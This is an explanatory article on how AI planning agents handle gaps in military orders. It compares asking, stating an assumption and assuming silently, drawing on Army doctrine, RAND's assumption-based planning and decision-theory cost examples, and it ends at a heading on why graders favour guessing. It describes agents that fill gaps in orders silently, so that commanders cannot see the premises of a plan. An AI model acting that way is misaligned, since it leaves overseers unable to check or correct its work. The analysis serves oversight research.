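# How AI agents fill gaps in military orders with unstated assumptions

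## What an order leaves out and what an agent may do about it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, software or planning systems. Armed forces have begun to use agents to help plan operations, but officers seldom give them complete orders. An order may leave out why the operation is happening, when it must be finished, where the unit may go or which troops it will have. The agent can then ask the person who gave the order, choose an answer and report the choice, or choose an answer and carry on without telling anyone. The last response, a silent assumption, is a problem for commanders because the finished plan looks the same as one based entirely on their orders.

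Human subordinates fill such gaps all the time, and armies want them to.

### Orders that are short on purpose

The U.S. Army's 2019 command manual, ADP 6-0, defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate. The Army's standard order has five paragraphs. The situation paragraph describes the enemy, friendly forces and the ground. The mission paragraph gives the unit's job: who is to do what, when, where and why. The execution paragraph sets out how the commander wants the operation to run and gives each subordinate unit its tasks. The sustainment paragraph covers supplies and medical care, and the command and signal paragraph covers who is in charge and how units will communicate. The U.S. Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), a catalogue of task verbs such as block, seize and secure, defines the "what" of a mission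 as an effect that a unit can normally measure and the "why" as the purpose behind it, and says a mission statement needs both.

Commander's intent is the short statement in an order of why the operation is taking place and what conditions the commander wants at the end, known as the end state. A statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down have to remember it. The purpose it gives is broader than the "why" of the mission. A battalion's mission may be to hold a bridge so that a brigade can cross, while the intent gives the reason for the brigade's crossing. This helps most when the plan breaks down. If the bridge collapses, a lieutenant who knows what the crossing was meant to achieve can look for another way to achieve it without waiting for new orders. The intent also sets limits on such initiative.

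Under mission command, the Army's approach to command, an order states the result and leaves the method to the subordinate. It also omits what standing procedures cover and what the force commonly understands. The idea goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force, so detail worked out in advance soon loses its value. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes his rule that orders grow shorter and more general the higher the authority, and that each level below adds the precision it needs. The leader on the spot often sees the situation best and can decide faster than by reporting up the chain and waiting for an answer.

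ADP 6-0 reprints an example from the American Civil War. In a letter of 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Six days later Sherman sent the plan and his own account of what Grant wanted, so Grant could check how Sherman had filled in what the order left out.

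This freedom depends on shared understanding, which the Army builds through common doctrine, schooling and training together. It also varies with the operation, since air assaults and river crossings, where several units must act in step, may need more detailed coordination and more central control. When an order omits a point, the commander may have left it open deliberately, thought it too obvious to mention, or forgotten it, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

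### Agents and the software around them

A language model by itself only turns input into output. The harness is the software around it that provides context and tools and controls when the model may act or ask questions. The harness first assembles the model's context, such as the order, a map, a list of units and the results of earlier steps. The model then proposes an action, such as searching an intelligence database or calling a route-planning program. The harness runs or blocks the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the plan is finished or the harness stops the run.

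*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on civilian computer tasks with information removed or made vague. How often an agent asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. So for an agent to ask its commander about a gap in an order, the model has to notice the gap and the harness has to allow the question.

Military use of language models is well established in targeting and much newer in planning. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and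 Targeting* announced a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets themselves. MeriTalk lists operational planning among the intended uses. Agent Network is one of the Pentagon's priority AI projects, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of these projects. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares courses of action (candidate plans for a mission). The Army took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype intended to draft plans and orders for the American commands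 in the Pacific and Europe. Other uses are still proposals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses ammunition resupply and the scheduling of air sorties as case studies of what such software could do.

Amar Marathe, who manages the COA-GPT programme, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. His team has built an interface that lets leaders direct agents by drawing on a shared map. Nichols (2026) is more confident. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, he argues that the military should treat agents as subordinates under mission command, giving them a commander's intent and the freedom to act when the commander is out of reach. His evidence comes from a hobby project in which he runs dozens of agents at home to search for underpriced computer hardware. The project gives some reason to think that agents can work from a general instruction,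 but little evidence of what they do when the instruction lacks something that matters in war.

Nichols accepts that an agent cannot answer for its actions as a person can, so the commander must own every risk. That will be hard if commanders lose track of what their agents are doing. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official said that many offices were beginning to deploy agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge.

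The analogy with human subordinates is probably weakest on shared understanding. A captain and a colonel who have trained together will often fill the same gap in an order the same way. An agent has only what its training and harness supply, which may not include the brigade's habits.

### Missing details, ambiguous details and three responses

Consider an order to a battalion, invented for illustration:

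> Block enemy movement on Route Blue east of the river by tomorrow morning. Engineers will support.

The order is underspecified because it omits some details and states others ambiguously, so several different actions fit it. Each missing or ambiguous detail is a gap. "By tomorrow morning" is ambiguous because it could be the deadline for the battalion to set out or for the road to be shut. The order omits how long the road must stay shut. Huang and colleagues built the same distinction into their tasks. In one, an agent had to write a sales report. The full version of the task named the authoritative source for the figures, the ambiguous version referred only to available sources, and the version with missing information gave no guidance on sources. A missing detail is harder to notice than an ambiguous one, because the agent has to know what a complete order would have contained.

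Huang and colleagues sort gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints of a task. Four kinds are more convenient for military orders: purpose, timing, boundaries and available forces. Purpose belongs with goals, boundaries with constraints, and forces mostly with context. Timing can belong with goals or constraints, since a deadline can be part of the goal or a limit on how to reach it.

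Sometimes the agent can close a gap by looking. The brigade's own order or the unit's standing procedures may hold the answer. If they do not, three responses remain:

- The agent can put a clarifying question to the person who gave the task, before acting on the missing detail.
- It can adopt a premise and report it, for instance by writing at the head of the plan that it has taken the deadline to mean "road closed by 06:00". This is a stated assumption whether or not the agent waits for a reply.
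- It can adopt the same premise, plan around it and mention it to nobody, which makes it a silent assumption.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, uses a similar scheme with the labels Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware covers an agent that answers without explicitly recognising that anything is missing. "Silent assumption" is slightly broader because it also includes an agent that noticed the gap and didn't mention it. A commander who reads only the finished plan cannot tell these two cases apart, although they call for different remedies.

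Human subordinates have versions of the first two responses. ADP 6-0 advises commanders to deliver their intent in person when possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points at once. It also expects subordinates, as far as they can, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. When they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they should act within the intent first and report when they are able. Mission command gives subordinates wide freedom to act without asking, in other words, but it still expects them to report. (Staff planning has its own, stricter rules for assumptions.)

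A statement that a plan adds to an order can be a sound inference, an assumption or a fabrication, depending on how it fits with the order, standing procedures and known facts. It is a sound inference if these leave only one reasonable reading. For example, the Route Blue order doesn't mention weapons, but an agent can soundly infer that troops should be posted to fire on anyone who tries to clear the engineers' obstacles, because the U.S. Army catalogue states that obstacles alone cannot accomplish a blocking task. The statement is an assumption if it fits the order but a different statement would fit equally well. It is a fabrication if it conflicts with the order, as when a plan records that no engineers are available.

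A fabrication that contradicts the order is easier to catch than a silent assumption, because anyone who compares the plan with the order can see the conflict. A silent assumption is compatible with the order, so the comparison does not expose it. In a borderline case, a plan may name a particular engineer company as though brigade had assigned it. This counts as an assumption because it contradicts nothing in the order, even though the agent has written it as fact. If the agent knows that the brigade's procedures always give that company to this battalion, the same statement is an inference.

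### Four gaps in the Route Blue order

Suppose Route Blue is a road that runs east to west and crosses the river on a bridge, with enemy units near the road on both banks. The battalion is on the west bank, and its planning agent has to produce a course of action.

The order gives no purpose, so two conflicting plans could both obey it as written. Perhaps friendly troops are withdrawing west over the bridge and the block is meant to protect them from pursuers. The battalion then faces east, keeps a lane open through its obstacles for the last friendly vehicles and plans its own way out. Or perhaps the brigade wants to trap the enemy force on the west bank before it can escape east. In that case the battalion faces west and closes the road completely from the start. Other units would also have to close the other exits, because in the Army's vocabulary a blocked enemy can still move in any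 other direction, and only a "fixed" enemy cannot move at all.

Timing includes both what must happen by the deadline and how long the block must last. If the block must be complete by morning, the battalion moves tonight and the engineers work in the dark, with less reconnaissance and more risk of accidents. If the battalion need only start by morning, it can scout the ground overnight, move at dawn and close the road around midday, but the enemy can use the road until then. According to the 2013 catalogue, a blocking task normally runs for a certain time or until a specific event. (The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) has since replaced the manual that contained the catalogue.) A block that lasts until the last friendly vehicle has crossed may be over in hours and needs a reliable signal that the vehicle has passed. One that lasts three days needs resupply, rest and perhaps a second unit to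 take over.

"East of the river" could describe where the battalion must stand or only where the enemy must be stopped. On the first reading, the battalion crosses, digs in on the far bank and depends on the bridge for supplies and retreat. On the second, it stays on the west bank, covers the eastern approach by fire across the water and puts its obstacles at the bridge. ADP 6-0 singles out river crossings, among other operations, for closer control, so a brigade commander may well want to decide personally whether the battalion crosses. An agent that treats the crossing as a routine detail takes that decision away from the commander.

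The plan also depends on who commands the engineers and what type they are. If brigade attaches a company with digging machines and mines to the battalion, the battalion commander can give it orders directly, and the plan can assign it obstacles hour by hour. If the engineers remain under brigade and serve several battalions, every request has to go through brigade headquarters, and the plan needs a fallback in case they arrive late or are busy elsewhere. The 2013 catalogue describes both arrangements for another kind of supporting unit, one that follows an attacking force, and leaves the choice to the commander who assigns the task. A company equipped for bridging is most useful to a battalion that intends to cross. An agent that finds only one engineer company in its list of units may simply plan with that one.

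If each of four gaps can be filled in two ways, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, even when the two questions about timing count as one. Some combinations make little sense. For example, a block that protects a night withdrawal is useless if the battalion sets out at dawn. Knowing the purpose rules out more combinations than any other single detail, because it settles which way the battalion faces and when the block can end, and narrows what the engineers must build. One sentence of commander's intent can therefore replace several missing details. For the same reason, a wrong unstated assumption about purpose affects the whole plan. Later choices are consistent with that assumption, so an officer who checks the plan for internal consistency will not find the error.

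## How military planners are taught to handle assumptions

Staff officers dealt with unstated assumptions in plans long before they had AI agents. Armies record what they have learned in doctrine, their official teaching on how to plan and fight. Doctrine is good evidence of what experienced officers think goes wrong, but weaker evidence of what staffs do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes American joint doctrine, which covers all the services, as official advice that ranks below the commander's own judgement.

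### Facts, assumptions and three tests

The main American manual on military planning is JP 5-0, which the Joint Staff revised in 2017 and again in December 2020. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* (Hammons, 2018) quotes the 2017 definitions. A fact is "a statement of information known to be true". A planning assumption is a supposition about the current situation or the future course of events that planners treat as true because they lack the facts. It must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) applies the same three tests. *Assumptions*, a Marine Corps University lesson for student planners, teaches that an assumption is invalid if it fails any of the lesson's tests.

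Suppose a staff is planning to land a brigade in an allied country and does not yet know whether the government will open its main port. The staff may assume that it will. The assumption is logical if the two countries have a defence treaty, realistic if the government has opened the port before, and essential because the staff cannot plan the landing without a port. The staff might also assume that the dockers will work through a public holiday. If the plan works either way, that assumption is not essential and the staff should leave it out.

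The test of realism is partly meant to stop planners from assuming away their difficulties. NATO forbids assumptions that remove a critical problem, for instance by ignoring something the enemy can do or by expecting unlikely successes from friendly forces. Hammons gives the example of a plan that assumes control of the sea within nine days of the operation's start. The plan should instead give the navy the task of winning that control. A planning agent would make the same mistake if it met the Route Blue deadline by assuming that the engineers were already at the bridge.

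These tests suit gaps in knowledge about the world, such as what the enemy will do or which units will be ready. Hammons gives planners eight categories as prompts, including available forces. When he wrote, the Pentagon updated its planning tables of forces every quarter, but the most detailed plans took 18 to 24 months to write, so planners had to assume which table would apply.

Planners can resolve a gap in what the commander wants by asking, because somebody at the higher headquarters knows the answer or can decide it. An assumption about an operation's purpose can be logical and realistic and still be wrong because nobody asked. NATO expects a commander's first guidance to the staff to cover which issues need clarifying with the superior command.

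### From mission analysis to an alternative plan

Staffs identify their assumptions during mission analysis, the planning step in which they work out what an order requires, what they know and what they must suppose. This step can be slow. Hammons, a former planner at U.S. Pacific Command, describes a hypothetical planning group with three days to produce an estimate for a regional commander. Its leader allows less than two hours for mission analysis, but six hours into the day the group has missed its first briefing because its members cannot agree which facts matter or which assumptions they need. Hammons advises keeping the list to what is necessary and sufficient.

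The staff then records its assumptions and, if possible, sends them to higher headquarters for validation. Marine Corps University explains that this is done because the higher commander should understand the risk the subordinate is accepting, and may decide to have the matter investigated. If the brigade reports its assumption about the port, it may learn that the embassy has already asked. The staff can go on planning with the stated assumption while it waits for a reply.

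Next the staff turns the assumption into a request for information. NATO planners give a reconnaissance team a ranked list of points to check on the ground, including key assumptions. The most important questions become commander's critical information requirements. Only the commander can approve these, and each is tied to a decision the commander expects to make. If the ships have to sail on Tuesday, the staff needs to know about the port before then.

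Depending on the answer, the staff either treats the assumption as a fact or has to replace it. NATO treats each assumption as a possible source of risk from the beginning and requires branch planning when one proves false. A branch is an alternative plan for a foreseeable turn of events. Here, it might be to land at a smaller port and move the heavy vehicles by rail. Planning can also restart after the operation has begun if the assumptions change significantly.

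Staffs usually leave assumptions out when they turn a plan into an order. Marine Corps University teaches that assumptions belong in plans and not in orders, because during execution they become risks. The 2006 edition of JP 5-0, quoted in Marshall's *The Joker Is Wild* (2011), told staffs to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the order. If a staff leaves any unresolved, the battalion receives decisions without the assumptions behind them, as does an AI agent that has only the order to read.

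### Assumptions inherited from above

Army training texts teach subordinate planners to treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts. If each battalion instead decided for itself whether, for example, a port would open, their plans would not fit together. The same texts require planners to revise their plans as information comes in and to tell the other staff sections promptly.

The 2006 edition of JP 5-0 had a milder version. Subordinate commanders were to treat assumptions from higher headquarters as true unless they had proof to the contrary, and to challenge any that looked unrealistic. The Joint Staff has revised the manual several times since, so the 2006 wording may not reflect current American doctrine. Under NATO's looser 2026 manual, operational-level planners are to consider the assumptions in their strategic guidance.

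The difference in wording between "treat as true" and "treat as a fact" is small, but it affects whether anyone checks the assumption. Suppose a corps staff assumes that a foreign government will allow the port to open on the third day. The division takes this as a fact and schedules its tanks to land on the fourth. The brigade's order gives only the tanks' arrival time, and a battalion plans an attack around it. The battalion commander cannot tell from the order that the attack depends on the foreign government's permission.

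Each headquarters can also add its own assumption. If three levels each add one that is 90 per cent likely to be right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A planner at the lowest level who mistakes the two inherited assumptions for facts would put that chance at 90 per cent.

A chain of agents could turn a guess into an accepted fact in the same way, and probably faster. If one agent summarises an order and drops the word "assumed", a second agent building a timetable from that summary gets a date with no sign that it was a guess. A captain puzzled by a figure can telephone the division to ask where it came from, but whether an agent can do anything similar depends on its harness.

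*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. One of its nine tradecraft standards is that analysts distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. The same practice would help here. An analyst who follows it marks an assumption in the report itself, where later readers can see it, rather than in a separate list that is easier to lose.

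### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

The U.S. Army has two routine checks on whether subordinates have understood an order. Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving the order. They tell the commander how they understand the intent, their own tasks and the relationship between their mission and those of other units. Later, after some planning, they give a backbrief to explain how they intend to accomplish the mission. Sherman's letter to Grant in April 1864 served much the same purpose.

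The confirmation brief can expose a misunderstanding of the purpose before anyone has built a plan on it. The backbrief is better at exposing assumptions about timing, boundaries and forces, since many of these arise only when somebody tries to assign units and times. Both checks miss a premise that neither the commander nor the subordinate thinks to mention. A subordinate can also repeat the commander's words without having settled what they mean. Language models restate text fluently, so an agent's confirmation brief would probably be weak evidence of understanding. Its backbrief would be better evidence if it had to give times, places and units.

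### Assumption-based planning

Backbriefs test one person's understanding of one order. RAND, a non-profit research institution, developed a method for the U.S. Army that searches a whole plan for its assumptions, including those that its authors never wrote down. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, calls them load-bearing.
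2. Find out which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period could overturn them.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn that a vulnerable assumption is failing. If the allied government postpones its vote on the port, the staff has such a warning.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds. Diplomats might negotiate access to the port early.
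5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for failure. Engineers might survey a second port now, while there is still time.

Planners can do the last three steps in any order or in parallel. Hedging takes the most thought, because they have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look at the choices in a plan and ask what would have to be true for each choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful to examine because an army could sensibly have chosen otherwise, while "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little because any army would want that. An analyst can start with only the finished plan, though the RAND team also interviewed the planners. A reviewer could examine an agent's plan in the same way, by asking why the battalion faces east or why the engineers start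 at midnight.

The RAND team tried the method on AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept from 1990 for how the Army would fight up to 15 years later. They read the documents, questioned the concept's developers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One assumption the developers had not recognised was that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. About a third of the listed assumptions were missing from documents that professionals had written with some care. This is a single case, and the true share may be higher because, as Dewar and colleagues accept, nobody can know when such a list is complete.

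RAND's definition of an assumption is broader than the one in JP 5-0. For example, Dewar and colleagues class "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement rather than a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement. They think serious disruption is most likely to come from judgements that have "ossified into 'facts'" inside an organisation. Planners don't apply the tests in JP 5-0 to these judgements, because they test only what they recognise as assumptions.

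Dewar and colleagues also disagree with Hammons about how long the list of assumptions should be. They would rather include too many than too few, although they consider 2,000 clearly excessive, and they want leaders to share in any decision to drop an important one. Hammons worries about the commander's time. The two positions are compatible if the staff keeps a long working list and briefs a short one, and Hammons himself separates what goes to the commander from what stays in the backup work. Someone still has to choose what goes on the short list, and a planner who underestimates an assumption's importance will leave it off. Assumption lists written by agents raise the same problem.

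The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. No comparison shows how many such assumptions ordinary planners would have found without the method. The 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, so it relies on whether planners find the method useful.

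Dewar's simplest technique is to show an outsider the planners' list of load-bearing assumptions, with a note that these are all they could think of. The outsider often adds something that seems obvious. This depends on the outsider having a different perspective, so a second copy of the same language model may be a poor choice.

### What human staffs leave unstated

Marshall, a retired brigadier general and former deputy director of plans at U.S. European Command, thought the doctrine of his day did too little about unstated assumptions. JP 5-0 required assumptions to be valid, but he complained that neither it nor any other manual offered a way to determine whether they were. JP 5-0 also gave the impression that managing assumptions ended when the order went out. He noted that experienced planners can miss their own implicit assumptions, sometimes because they seem too obvious to write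 down.

Marshall's example is an operation to evacuate civilians from a foreign country. The commander's intent may be clear: move all American citizens and certain other nationals to safety and secure the embassy. But the planners are still assuming that evacuees can reach the collection points, that a safe haven will be available and that there will be enough aircraft or ships. Even a well-written intent can leave open whether troops must go and fetch people if the roads are closed. Marshall recommends a table that links every assumption to a decision, the information needed to check it and a branch plan. The table also rates how likely each assumption is to hold and how much depends on it.

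Marshall argues from experience and history. The Schlieffen Plan, Germany's opening plan in the First World War, assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks. Cases like this show how much damage a bad assumption can do, but they are little evidence of how often staffs leave assumptions unstated. They also mix unstated assumptions with untested ones, since planners can state an assumption and still fail to test it.

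Shattuck's study of commander's intent, published in the Army journal *Military Review* in 2000, comes closer to a measurement. Four active-duty battalions took part, each with four company commanders. Each battalion staff received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write its own order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to their battalion commander. They believed the exercise was ordinary practice in writing orders.

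An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their assigned mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described how they expected each company to respond, and the company commanders separately gave their own responses. In both situations, the intent statement contained enough information to guide a decision.

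Four battalions, each with four companies and two reports, produced 32 cases. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. In another three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but he accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, the figure falls to 11 of 32, or 34 per cent.

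The experiment was small and did not count silent assumptions, and a response that surprised the battalion commander was not necessarily a bad one. Still, these officers shared doctrine and schooling, had two weeks to prepare and had briefed their plans back, and they often filled the gap differently from their commander when the situation changed. A backbrief covers the plan as it stands, so it may reveal little about what a subordinate will do when the plan fails. The officers had worked for their commander for between one week and 21 months, and the results did not suggest that those with longer service did better. Shared service may therefore give human subordinates less of an advantage over AI agents than expected.

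The company commanders who matched the intent referred specifically to it and to the procedures in the battalion order. Those who missed it generally did not mention the intent statement. Some refused to act without more information, and some understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently from their battalion commander. As with the three lenient judgements, a commander who reviews an agent's plan may accept reasoning that sounds right and overlook that the decision differs from what the commander intended.

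Shattuck also describes a brigade commander at the Army's desert training centre in California who took pride in his intent statements. One was long and consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the mission, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion got its part wrong, another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one.

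## When guessing, stating or asking costs least, and why training favours guessing

In Shattuck's experiment, some company commanders acted on a wrong reading of the intent and others refused to act without more information. Either can be the worse mistake, depending on how likely the reading is to be right, how much harm a wrong one does and how much is lost by taking the time to find out. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines these into one comparison. The numbers used here are invented, and those for a real order have to come from people who know the operation.

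### Guessing or asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's best reading of a gap is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. A silent assumption costs nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, which averages (1 − p)L. A question to a reliable superior, who knows the answer and gives it correctly, costs c and removes the error. Asking is therefore cheaper than guessing when

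> (1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent reads "east of the river" in the Route Blue order to mean that the battalion must cross, and that this reading has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If crossing by mistake carries a loss of 100 and asking brigade a loss of 15, guessing silently carries an average loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if its reading is more than 85 per cent likely to be right.

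This inequality is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues apply it to language-model agents. For each possible question, their agent estimates how well its best action would turn out, on average, once it had the answer, and subtracts how well its best action would turn out now. If no question would gain more than asking it would lose, the agent acts. In the Route Blue case, the best action now loses 20 on average and would lose nothing after a reliable answer, so the answer is worth 20. An answer that could not change the plan is worth nothing, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. If the bridge has already collapsed and the battalion has to stay on the west bank whatever brigade meant, the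 agent has no reason to ask.

The cost of asking varies more than a single letter suggests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person, and counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task as separate costs. An agent can keep working on anything that does not depend on the answer, so it can be worth asking sooner when the agent has other work to do. If 10 of the 15 points in the Route Blue case are delay, and the agent can use the wait to plan ammunition and routes to the river, the question costs about 5 points. But every question also takes the person's attention from the other agents, and the paper shows that no rule that looks at each agent separately can be optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how tasks delay one another cost 18 to 31 per cent less, on average, than three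 common rules for when to ask.

Superiors can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users' preferences, treats replies to questions as having their own error rate. If brigade's duty officer gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 15 + 0.05 × 100 = 20, the same as from guessing.

### Stating the assumption and relying on review

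An agent that states its assumption pays a small cost s, for writing the line and for somebody to read it. If the assumption is right, nothing more happens. If it is wrong, a reviewer catches it with probability d and the staff corrects the plan at cost r. Otherwise the full loss L follows. The expected loss is

> s + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L]

For the river boundary, let s = 2 and r = 10.

| Response | Expected loss |
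|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 20 |
| Clarifying question | 15 |
| Stated assumption, reviewer catches 60% of errors | 11.2 |
| Stated assumption, reviewer catches 20% of errors | 18.4 |

Stating an assumption and asking about it both cost 15 when d, the share of wrong assumptions that reviewers catch, is 7/18, or about 0.39. Above that share stating costs least, and below it asking does. Stating already costs less than guessing silently once d passes 0.11. The formula leaves out reviewers who "correct" an assumption that was right, and including them would raise the cost of stating somewhat.

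All of this depends on d, which has to be measured in trials with reviewers and which varies with the agent's other behaviour. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Two of every three responses contained a planted error that broke a requirement in the written brief. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 per cent of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39 per cent, and accepted errors more often on topics that the assistant had asked about. An officer who has just told an agent which engineers it will get may likewise check the rest of the engineer plan less closely. This evidence is only suggestive, because the participants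 were consumers and the difference in how often each group named the error in writing was small enough to be chance.

### Several gaps in one order

If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of guessing each of the four gaps in the Route Blue order correctly, and the guesses are independent, it has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of producing a fully correct plan. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need about a 97 per cent chance of guessing each gap correctly.

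The average loss from silent guessing depends on how the errors combine. If each wrong guess adds a loss of 100, four silent guesses lose 80 on average, while asking four separate questions loses 60. If a single error ruins the plan and further errors add nothing, the average loss from guessing is 59, slightly less than from asking. Asking about only one gap is then not worthwhile, because the other three can still ruin the plan. It is better to put all four questions in one message. If the loss from having brigade deal with that message is 25, asking is clearly better than guessing.

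An agent that asks also has to find every gap. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test on ambiguous programming requests, found that Gemini-2.5-Flash asked the needed question for 27 per cent of requests with one ambiguity. For requests with two, it asked both needed questions 8 per cent of the time, close to the 7 per cent expected if it had an independent 27 per cent chance of asking about each.

The guesses are seldom independent, because an agent that misreads the purpose tends to guess the other gaps wrong too. This correlation makes a fully correct plan more likely, up to 80 per cent if the four guesses are always right or wrong together. But it also lowers d, because the errors in a wrong plan are consistent with one another, and it makes a question about purpose more useful than questions about the other gaps. If knowing the purpose let the agent guess each of the other three gaps right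 95 per cent of the time, that one question would raise the chance of a fully correct plan to 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

Correlated guesses are more worrying. If ten battalions receive the same wording and their agents guess independently, about two will misread it. If all ten use the same model and make the same guess, there is a one-in-five chance that they are all wrong, with no neighbour in the right place to help. A second copy of the model would make a poor reviewer, because it would probably interpret the wording the same way. With d = 0, stating the assumption costs 22, more than leaving it unstated.

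### When the link is down or the act is final

If communications fail, c rises. In Wang and colleagues' model, the person is available in each period with a fixed probability a, so an agent waits 1/a periods on average for an answer. When a falls from one half to one twentieth, the average wait grows from two periods to twenty. Once c exceeds 20 for the question about the river, guessing is better than asking. The agent can still state its guess, because the battalion's own officers can read the plan even when nobody can reach brigade. They may not know what brigade meant, but they can decide whether to accept the risk. They can also lower L by choosing actions that suit both readings for as long as possible, such as scouting both banks before committing anyone to the far one.

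When an act is irreversible, noticing a mistake afterwards does not reduce the loss. If the engineers demolish the bridge on a wrong assumption, r therefore equals L. Stating the assumption then has an expected loss of 22 however attentive the reviewer is, compared with 15 for asking. Stating helps only if the agent waits for approval before the demolition, and the delay makes the expected loss about the same as for asking. Irreversible mistakes are also likely to cause larger losses. If wrongly destroying the bridge means a loss of 1,000, asking is worthwhile unless the agent is more than 98.5 per cent likely to be right.

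The worst case is an irreversible decision when the battalion cannot contact brigade. If it waits, the enemy may cross. The officer in charge has to weigh that risk against the harm from a wrong demolition, and the agent can help by showing which assumption the choice depends on.

### Initiative

Asking about every gap in an order has serious drawbacks. Mission command relies on subordinates to take initiative. A lieutenant who radios the battalion about every detail an order omits ties up the commander and misses opportunities, and an agent that did the same would be useless. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores language models on whether they find out what a user wants and on how much conversation they need. One model, K2-Think V2, succeeded relatively often but got a strongly negative score because it asked too many questions.

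The inequality supports the objection for most gaps. Suppose the order doesn't say which of two good tracks the supply trucks should use, the agent's choice is 90 per cent likely to suit the brigade, and a wrong choice costs 5. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.5, and asking costs 15. Over twenty gaps like this, guessing costs 10, stating every assumption costs at least 40, and asking every time costs 300. The agent should choose the tracks itself and ask only about the river.

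The Army's rules for initiative fit the same comparison. They let subordinates act before reporting when c is high, such as when the commander is out of reach. A clear statement of intent raises p, so subordinates can decide more without asking. The duty to report makes them state their assumptions, which takes little time if the report is short.

A harder version of the objection is that an agent doesn't know p, L or c. If it believes its reading of the river boundary is 95 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is 80, it will put the expected loss from guessing at 5 instead of 20, and guess without asking. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities themselves, and their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. But in their guessing games the experimenters fixed the value of a correct answer and the penalty for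 asking a question, which nobody does in war. A simpler approach is for the commander to list the decisions an agent must always refer upwards, such as any river crossing. This treats L as very large for those decisions and leaves the agent free on the rest.

### Why graders and raters favour a guess

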